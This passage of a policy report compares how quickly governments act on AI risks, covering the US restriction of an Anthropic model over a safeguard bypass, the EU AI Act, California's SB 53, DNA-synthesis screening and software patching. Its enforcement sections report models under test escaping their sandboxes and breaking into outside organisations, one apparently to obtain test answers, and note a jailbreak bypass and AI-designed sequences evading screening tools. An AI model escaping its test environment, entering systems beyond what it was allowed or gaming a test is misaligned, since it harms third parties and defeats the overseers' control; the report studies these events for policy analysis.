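The technical side was less ready, though the government had some of the capacity it needed and mostly didn't use it. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico, as quoted by PYMNTS, that there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts". That is somewhat unfair to CAISI, which had been hiring experts since 2024. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its head reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. But the decision came out of a struggle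 among presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members, and the evaluations seem to have had little effect on it.

CAISI played a larger part in the models' return. It stress-tested the classifier that Anthropic had retrained to stop the reported bypass, according to CyberScoop. To have the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on procedures for its current and future models and to report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

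At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on June 26. Approval for a general launch was reported 12 days later, on July 8, before the voluntary framework was finished. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic served as an implicit threat, so requests to other companies are voluntary only in name. OpenAI's chief executive publicly called the restricted launch "bad news", which fits that reading, although the company had been discussing its plans with the government anyway.

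### What the speed cost

The clearest drawback was that the letter restricted access by nationality, although the government's complaint was that someone could get past Fable 5's safeguards. The letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that such a rule could keep out researchers needed to fix the problem. It also cut off allies. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU lost access to Mythos only days after Anthropic had offered it, following weeks of negotiation. Restricting foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis.

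The facts were also disputed when the government acted. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the bypass enabled a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the bypass minor. A public technical assessment might have settled much of this after a short delay. The British institute had produced one for Mythos Preview in six days.

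Outsiders had little chance to check the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed it and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The legal argument also has a gap, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House passed a bill to extend them to such access. Four days before the letter, Heath (2026) had objected in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the June order relied on wide executive discretion and avoided ordinary rulemaking.

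There is still a decent case for acting first. Ordinary rulemaking takes far longer than an attacker needs to exploit a working jailbreak, and the government reversed its order within three weeks. The Center for American Progress, a harsh critic, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a similar power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

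Such a law would still need evaluators whom both sides trust, and building up a body of them before regulating would make a quick decision much easier to defend. A second-best option is for the government to say in advance which tests will count. The companies may learn this from the secret framework, but no one else can use it to judge whether a restriction is justified.

### The September accord

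On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes. It contained four commitments and no deadlines. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets them out:

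- By December 31, 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The first deadline falls 93 days after the signing and 28 days after the companies agreed to it. That is very fast for a new safeguard, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already have safety teams, and Anthropic had outside auditors review an early design of its ASL-3 security. Some companies could probably meet the December deadline by giving existing staff and contractors a new title.

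December 31 is the target for recruiting auditors. Auditing is harder than recruiting, and the accord sets no date for finishing an audit, so the lead time for audits is still unknown. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Several companies' models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, so an auditor would have cases to examine.

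An auditor also depends on its client for access, and usually for its fee. A government institute has less reason to please the company, but in Britain and the United States it also has to ask for access. The Great American AI Act would partly address this problem by having CAISI license auditors. Companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations.

### An international comparison: the IAEA

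An inspection body that answers to many governments can take much longer to set up. The best-known precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons.

| Event | Date | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| President Eisenhower proposes an agency at the United Nations | December 8, 1953 | – |
| Governments approve its statute | October 23, 1956 | Almost 3 years |
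| The statute enters into force | July 29, 1957 | 3 years and 7 months |
| The agency's board adopts its first inspection rules | January 1961 | About 7 years |
| First inspections | 1962 | 8 to 9 years |

More than four years passed between the agency's legal founding and its first inspections. Governments had to agree on how far foreign inspectors could intrude, and the Soviet Union and India were among those that resisted strict controls. Technology wasn't the main obstacle, since the early work was mostly checking records and counting nuclear material. The first rules covered only small reactors. There was little to inspect at first, so part of the delay may reflect a lack of demand rather than slow work.

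An international body for AI could start faster if it only tested models that companies volunteered. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up institutes similar to Britain's that could supply staff and methods. A right to inspect any company's models would probably require a treaty, which is what took longest in the IAEA's history. The United States currently prefers agreements with individual countries and companies, which makes such a treaty less likely.

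The IAEA also needed decades to widen its powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, required member states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. Inspectors still concentrated on the material that states declared. Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency approved stronger inspection rights in 1997, more than 43 years after Eisenhower's speech, and each country still has to agree to them separately.

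## Laws and technical standards: the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

The AI Act gives the European Union a legal right to demand access to companies' models, which the British and American testing bodies lack. The EU took more than five years to obtain that right. California's SB 53, a much narrower law, took effect almost 23 months after a state senator introduced its forerunner. Regulators first had a serious reason to use the two laws in the summer of 2026, when models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers.

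### The AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on April 21, 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each agreed on its own version before negotiators reached a deal. The first five dates in the table have passed, and the last two follow the current schedule.

| Step | Date | Months since proposal | Months since previous step |
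|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 21, 2021 | 0 | – |
| Negotiators reach a deal | December 9, 2023 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| Act enters into force | August 1, 2024 | 39.4 | 7.8 |
| Duties begin for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | 51.4 | 12.0 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | 63.4 | 12.0 |
| Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 | 79.4 | 16.0 |
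| Duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2, 2028 | 87.4 | 8.0 |

Negotiations took half of the 63 months before enforcement of the EU AI Act. Lawmakers deliberately included another 24 months of notice periods. None of the Act's requirements applied when it entered into force, and the first bans, on practices such as social scoring, took effect six months later.

From August 2025 to August 2026, developers of general-purpose models had duties that nobody could enforce. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on warnings from a panel of independent scientists in the meantime. But the panel also started late, and it probably contributed little for most of that year. When the Commission announced that enforcement was starting, it described the panel's first meeting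 as recent (reposted in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

The Commission created its AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, in January 2024 (DLA Piper, 2025), six months before the Act entered into force. In 2026 Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, compared with 100 or more technical staff at the British institute. The detailed procedure for evaluating models and imposing fines took effect on August 10, 2026, eight days after the powers to do so, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

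### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's original proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, set strict duties for "high-risk" ones such as hiring and policing, and left most others unregulated. A general-purpose model doesn't fit this scheme, because the same model can write advertisements, rank job applicants or find software flaws, and its developer can't know what customers will do with it.

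Council drafts of the AI Act mentioned general-purpose AI from November 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position the Council adopted on December 6, 2022, six days after the release, left the exact requirements for the Commission to settle later. Parliament, which voted on June 14, 2023, had time to react and added separate duties for the developers of large models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, and how to regulate these models became one of the hardest questions in the final talks.

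The compromise has two tiers of requirements. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test those models, including by attacking them, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

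The second tier covers much of what companies had promised in their own safety policies. None of it was in the 2021 proposal, so counting from April 2021 overstates how long these rules took. The duties began 25.6 months after Parliament's vote, and the Commission's power to enforce them began 37.6 months after it. The rules were added to a bill already halfway through the process, so a government starting a new bill would probably need longer.

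### How a standards committee reaches agreement

The Act describes most of its duties for high-risk AI systems in general terms. For example, it requires providers to run a quality management system but leaves many of the details to harmonised standards. A company that follows one of these standards gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume it meets the matching part of the law unless they can show otherwise.

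The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, seven months before the deal on the Act itself. The request went to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, does the drafting:

1. National bodies send experts, many of them from companies, who write the text in working groups. Another 17 organisations can comment, including Europe's trade union confederation, according to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.
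2. The committee looks for consensus. Unanimity isn't necessary, but no important group should still be opposing the text on a substantial point.
3. The draft goes out for an "enquiry", in which the national bodies collect comments and vote.
4. The experts deal with the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote on the final text.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The Commission then checks it against the Act and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and only then does the presumption of conformity apply.

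Objectors have a lot of power to delay the second step. The committee struggled even to decide which standards to write and what each should cover, according to a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Smith, who chairs an industry consortium on AI quality, describes heated arguments among hundreds of experts about working methods and who may take part. The Act also contains requirements that no international standard covers, so the committee couldn't rely on existing texts alone.

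The committee missed its original deadline of April 30, 2025, and then a revised date in August. On October 23, 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that, as an exceptional measure, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote on a delayed standard if the enquiry vote was positive, and leave the comments for the next edition. This saves time, but companies may get a first edition with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

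The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, was approved on July 12, 2026, and the Commission cited it on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert. The citation came about 41 months after the request, slightly longer than the Act took from proposal to entry into force. The Commission's review took only three of those months. EN 18286 covers just one of the high-risk duties, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes work on the others as still under way. The full set will therefore take longer than 41 months.

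### The postponed high-risk duties

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were supposed to apply from August 2, 2026. About fifty companies asked the EU to "stop the clock" in 2025, according to ActuIA's *New Milestone for the AI Act*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, opposed a delay that September, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, but the Commission proposed one two months later.

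The Commission wanted to link the start of the duties to the arrival of the standards. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, and reached a deal on May 7, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* took effect on July 27, six days before the first of the old deadlines. It delays the start by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and by 12 months, to August 2, 2028, for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. The regulation's stated reasons are late standards and guidance, and member states that were slow to set up their national authorities.

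Systems put on the market before the new dates have even longer, because the duties apply only once the company significantly changes their design. Even without such a change, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, more than nine years after the original proposal.

The EU took about eight months to pass the postponement, compared with 39 months for the Act. The regulation that postponed the rules also bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent. That ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, less than seven months after the deal. A narrow rule that doesn't need a technical standard can evidently take effect much faster.

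The postponement did not change the duties for general-purpose models. The high-risk duties mostly concern fair treatment and product safety, so delaying them has little direct effect on whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

### The Code of Practice

Developers of general-purpose models also needed technical detail, and much sooner. The Act called for a code of practice by May 2, 2025. Work began on September 30, 2024 with almost 1,000 participants, and the Commission published the finished code on July 10, 2025, 69 days late but only 283 days after work began. Arendt notes that the Commission and the member states confirmed the code as adequate on August 1, one day before the duties began.

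The code took much less time than the standards, probably mainly because independent experts chosen by the AI Office wrote it. The experts took comments from companies, academics and campaigners but didn't need their agreement. They could also borrow from safety policies that leading developers had already published, whereas JTC 21 had to cover AI in everything from border control to medical devices.

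The code was quicker to produce than a standard, but it has less legal force. It is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. Following it helps a company demonstrate compliance, but under the 2026 regulation, codes of this kind give no presumption of conformity. This may be a good trade for a fast-moving technology, since experts can revise a code without restarting negotiations among national standards bodies, though a company facing a fine would still prefer the legal protection of a standard.

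### California's two bills

California's process is simpler than the EU's, with one legislature and one governor. A new law ordinarily takes effect the following January. Getting a result within 6 to 12 months requires a faster route, such as an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, or an order from the governor (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both chambers had passed it by the end of August. OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it and called the risks it was meant to address hypothetical. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

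Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies manage their own risks but must disclose how they do it. Senator Scott Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature, and on July 9, 2025 he expanded it along these lines (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

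SB 53 became law 82 days after it was expanded and took effect after 176. Those figures make California look faster than it was, because legislators and companies had already spent a year arguing about SB 1047. California took 22.8 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to put binding duties on developers, compared with 51.4 months in the EU.

### What lawmakers removed from SB 1047

Wiener calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre.

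| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Required, and large developers must publish it |
| Annual outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Report to the state on a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |

SB 53 doesn't set a standard for the safety plan. Developers only have to describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks (those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage), according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Before the bill passed, legislators cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and limited incident reports largely to cases of physical harm, according to ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law*. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish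 Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

SB 53's limits on reporting mattered within seven months. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that SB 53 expressly excludes incidents during safety evaluations. A state official confirmed at a hearing on August 10 that OpenAI had no duty to report the incident.

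The lack of mandatory audits also limited what outsiders could learn. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate the break-in, but only what happened during an 18-day period. The researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, more than a month before the 18-day period.

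Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state policy by very roughly two years. The dates alone suggest one year, because SB 1047 would have begun to bind companies in January 2025 and SB 53 did so in January 2026. Two years is more plausible for outside audits, which California still doesn't require. The estimate depends on a stricter law surviving opposition from industry and the federal government.

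Newsom's office replies that SB 53 was designed to be updated. According to Moses, the governor issued an order on September 18, 2026, giving state agencies until November 16 to recommend rules on outside verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting. Two new laws create a voluntary scheme for approved auditors and, from 2029, a register of auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. OpenAI now wants SB 53 strengthened.

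New York and Illinois quickly followed California's narrow bill with their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's.

### Is law too slow for AI?

The dates support the critics fairly well. The Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT's release and couldn't enforce rules for such models until more than three and a half years after the release. California was much quicker, but its reporting requirement didn't cover the first big incident.

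Passing laws sooner may not help, because an early law can lock in the wrong rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, presents SB 53 as a way to avoid this. The state first makes companies disclose what they know, and legislators later use that evidence to write better rules. This approach makes sense if the disclosures cover the incidents that matter, but in July 2026 they did not.

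Defenders of regulation also argue that a law starts to work before it binds anyone, because companies prepare for it. Their best evidence is the Code of Practice, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed by August 2025, according to datenschutz notizen, a year before the Commission could fine them. But several of these companies already had safety policies, so it is hard to know how much they changed to sign.

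A Future of Life Institute assessment cited by KQED found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned their promises to pause development at certain danger levels. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 contains a general duty to pause at such levels. Companies may well prepare for a coming law's requirements while dropping promises that go further.

Preparation also depends on companies believing the deadline will hold. The EU postponed its high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, so a firm that was ready by the original date spent its money 16 months before it had to. A competitor that waited, or lobbied for a delay, did better. Firms now have less reason to start early for the new deadline.

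The defenders seem right that the prospect of a law gets companies to write policies and sign codes. It is less clear that a future law gets them to reveal embarrassing facts or accept large costs. For those, a regulator probably needs powers it can already use.

### The first signs of enforcement

The AI Office's handling of the 2026 break-ins supports this. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had entered three outside organisations, voluntarily gave the office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and used its new powers to send formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

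On October 9, 68 days after the powers began, Virkkunen spoke about the first requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether companies test models in environments the models can't escape from. On the same day, the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

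As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The investigations could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also announced an investigation into the OpenAI break-in. It is hard to tell whether companies are following SB 53. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether any were. The state's first summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027 and will be anonymised, according to ZwillGen.

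The EU's case may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research, which some lawyers argue covers models still in testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the companies dispute this, the EU's courts may have to settle it. The Commission has had its powers since August 2026, but it could take years to find out whether they cover a model that escapes before release.

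## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can check each order and the customer who placed it before shipping. The first software for this is about 25 years old. The US government made screening a condition of research funding in 2024, withdrew that rule in 2025 and replaced it in November 2026. The new rule won't be in full force until October 2027.

### How a supplier checks an order

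Laboratories buy DNA online by sending a supplier the sequence they want, written in the four letters of the genetic code. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe checks that fit into four steps:

1. The supplier confirms who the customer is, compares the name with government blacklists and looks for warning signs, such as an unusual way of paying.
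2. Software compares the order with known sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. It also works out which proteins the DNA would produce and compares those.
3. An expert looks at any match, since many are false alarms.
4. If the match is real, the supplier asks what the DNA is for and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. It then fills the order or refuses it, and can report the customer to the FBI.

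An AI model can give someone instructions but not genetic material. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls DNA synthesis the key chokepoint because it turns a digital sequence into physical DNA. Screening orders works the same way whether the advice came from a jailbroken model or from a stolen or open-weight one, where misuse classifiers can't help.

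Ordering DNA is only the first step in making a pathogen, and there are other ways to get one. Some biologists therefore consider screening requirements largely for show. They argue that the real barrier is practical laboratory skill, and that research institutions already supervise dangerous work. The first argument gets weaker if AI models can replace some of that skill.

### How much screening might reduce the risk

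For its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It also asked how the risk would change if language models gained certain abilities, and if governments and companies took certain precautions. The table gives the experts' median answers from the full study.

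| Scenario | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| Models gain several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| Models gain these abilities, but DNA screening is mandatory and the models have safeguards | About 0.4% |

On these figures, the two precautions together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The experts had no past AI-enabled epidemics to check their guesses against, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size. The last estimate assumes both precautions, so screening accounts for only part of the reduction. It also assumes that screening is mandatory, which it still isn't for privately funded buyers in the United States.

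### From voluntary checks to a federal rule

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the supplier Blue Heron Biotech agreed to try Blackwatch, a program that compared orders with the sequences of regulated pathogens. In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards and proposed tying research funding to the use of suppliers that met them. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, because it would be easier to update than a law and wouldn't require the government to set up a regulator.

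In November 2009, five suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a screening protocol, 11 months before the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its guidance.

| Step | Date | Years since 2010 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| HHS publishes voluntary guidance | October 12, 2010 | 0 |
| HHS publishes revised voluntary guidance | October 2023 | 13.0 |
| President Biden's AI order calls for a funding condition | October 30, 2023 | 13.0 |
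| White House publishes its screening framework | April 29, 2024 | 13.5 |
| Planned start of the framework's first stage | April 26, 2025 | 14.5 |
| President Trump orders a replacement | May 5, 2025 | 14.6 |
| White House publishes the replacement | November 5, 2026 | 16.1 |
| Replacement due to be in full force | October 2027 | 17.0 |

The voluntary guidance worked fairly well. The J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, reported in 2015 that most suppliers followed it. By 2024, according to Mehta and Hopkins, the major suppliers commonly screened their orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

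The inconsistency matters because a customer turned away by one supplier can try another. Screening also puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage on price, and it takes up a growing share of their costs as DNA gets cheaper while expert review remains expensive. Unlike better software, a duty on every supplier to screen could solve both problems.

Suppliers that screen orders can still miss dangerous ones. In a 2024 test that Epstein and colleagues describe, 36 of 38 suppliers were willing to sell disguised material from which someone could have reconstructed a regulated virus. The industry consortium called the test misleading because the suppliers knew that the orders were connected to well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That objection is reasonable for the checks on customers but less convincing for the checks on sequences.

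### What caused the delays

Technical limits explain some of the early delay. In 2010 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence alone whether it would make an organism dangerous. HHS therefore told suppliers to screen for pathogens and toxins that were already regulated. It left out short single strands of DNA, which were harder to screen and less useful for building a pathogen. These limits narrowed what a rule could cover, but the government could still have required suppliers to screen for the regulated pathogens, as many were already doing.

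Drafting the guidance took longer. HHS held meetings about revising it in 2018, then let the work lapse. It started again in August 2020, published a draft in April 2022 and finished in October 2023, about 38 months after the restart. Much of the criticism of the draft concerned the definition of a "sequence of concern", a sequence that should trigger a closer look. The White House changed its definition between the April and September 2024 versions of the framework, from any sequence unique to a regulated pathogen to sequences known to make the pathogen harmful.

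The definition of a sequence of concern also affects what screening software flags. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence*, Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) compared several screening tools and found that disagreements usually came from a single tool. They traced the disagreements to different definitions or different search methods.

The work went much faster once a president wanted a funding condition. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office (OSTP), came out 182 days after Biden's order. Researchers and suppliers then had almost a year to prepare.

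The change of government undid much of this. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, before NIST and the Department of Homeland Security had produced the standards and stress tests it asked for. On May 5, nine days after the framework's planned start, he ordered a replacement within 90 days, and he also wanted a plan by November 2025 for research without federal funding. The replacement arrived 15 months late. Meanwhile, the 2023 guidance was still in effect on a literal reading, but some researchers told Epstein and colleagues that the framework had replaced it, which would mean nothing applied once the framework was gone.

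The change of government delayed some screening requirements more than others. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the 2024 framework required suppliers to screen sequences of 200 or more nucleotides (letters) from April 2025 and would have lowered the minimum to 50 on October 13, 2026. The new policy starts at 50 and should be in full force in October 2027, so screening at the 200-nucleotide minimum is about two and a half years late and screening at the 50-nucleotide minimum is about one year late.

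The new administration isn't responsible for all of the delay. The old framework let suppliers vouch for their own compliance, and the tests needed to check their claims didn't exist yet. A version with proper checks might have been delayed under any president.

### The November 2026 policy

Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explains that NIST will set the standards and verify the screening tools. HHS will keep a public list of approved suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

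A new benchtop DNA synthesiser must block any job that a verified screening tool hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

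Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals have no such duty. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that about three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funding. Suppliers that want their business may find it simplest to screen everyone. A supplier that sells only to privately funded customers has little reason to screen, and a person with bad intentions would presumably look for such a supplier.

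*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays reactions that *Science* collected from American specialists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but worried that it leaves out short sequences and people without federal grants. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in laboratories. Manufacturers are encouraged but not required to buy these back or exchange them. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work it has to do in a short time.

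The policy also comes from the executive branch, so the next president could withdraw it, as Trump did with Biden's. A law would be harder to undo. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026 that would require every company selling synthetic DNA in the United States to screen its orders and customers. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists a House bill on the subject, introduced on August 31, as still in committee.

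The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed a June 2026 open letter asking Congress for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Industry opposition was the main obstacle to California's SB 1047, but it doesn't seem to be the main one here. Mehta and Hopkins put more of the blame on how few bills Congress passes, and on jurisdictional disputes that can block even bipartisan bills.

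### Britain and the European Union

Britain published screening guidance similar to the American guidance of 2023 on October 8, 2024. The government asks suppliers to verify every customer's identity and have customers update their details every 18 months. Compliance is voluntary, and Britain has no equivalent of the American funding condition.

The European Commission went further on December 16, 2025, when it proposed a Biotech Act that would require every company selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders. National authorities would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5 percent of a company's worldwide yearly revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. Even if it does, suppliers may get time to prepare, as companies did under the AI Act, so the American funding rule will probably apply first, though the European law would cover far more buyers.

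Either could affect suppliers elsewhere. China has no national screening rules, but some of its large suppliers, including BGI, have joined the industry consortium and say they screen. Mehta and Hopkins think a requirement covering the whole US market could apply to roughly half the world's orders, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

### AI-designed sequences

Screening software looks for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones. AI design tools can propose a protein that might do the same thing as a known toxin but has a different sequence. In October 2025 researchers from Microsoft, the suppliers IDT and Twist Bioscience, and several other organisations showed that such designs could get past some screening tools, and they helped develop a software patch. Epstein and colleagues report that in a second attempt the patched software missed 3 percent of the malicious orders.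 A sequence the software misses wouldn't necessarily produce a working toxin, so the 3 percent doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools in the age of AI-assisted* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a harder test of four patched tools, in which the AI-altered sequences were broken into short pieces. Two of the tools reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and the other two did better after an upgrade. These results appeared in June 2026, eight months after the first study and more than a year before the US policy is due to fully require screening at 50 nucleotides. Publication dates are only a rough guide to how quickly the developers worked, but they suggest an update takes months.

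Horvitz still considers it urgent to find other screening methods, because AI-enabled threats will keep changing. An update also helps only once suppliers install it. The new policy addresses this by having NIST test both the tools and the suppliers, if NIST gets the money. The funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 are for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 percent to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

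## Repairing software and replacing cryptography

A repair to a common program, or a replacement for the encryption behind most internet traffic, has to reach thousands of organisations that each decide when to install it, whereas an update to DNA screening software only has to reach the companies that sell DNA. AI has made software flaws much quicker to find, but most of those that Anthropic reported in 2026 had no known patch by November. Replacing encryption takes even longer. In 2016 the US government asked for designs that would resist quantum computers, and its agencies have until 2030 to finish switching to them.

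### From a flaw to an installed patch

A software flaw that an attacker can use, called a vulnerability, normally goes through six stages:

1. **Discovery.** A person or an AI model finds something that looks like a flaw.
2. **Triage.** Someone reproduces it, checks that it is real and judges how serious it is.
3. **Report.** The finder privately tells the program's maintainers, the people who look after its code, and gives them a fixed time before publishing the details.
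4. **Fix.** The maintainers write a patch and test that it closes the hole without breaking anything else.
5. **Release.** They publish a new version, often with a public warning.
6. **Installation.** Everyone who uses the program updates their own copies. If the program is part of another product, the manufacturer may have to issue an update first.

The lead time for a patch ends when installation is complete. The danger can rise briefly after a release, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what the patch repaired.

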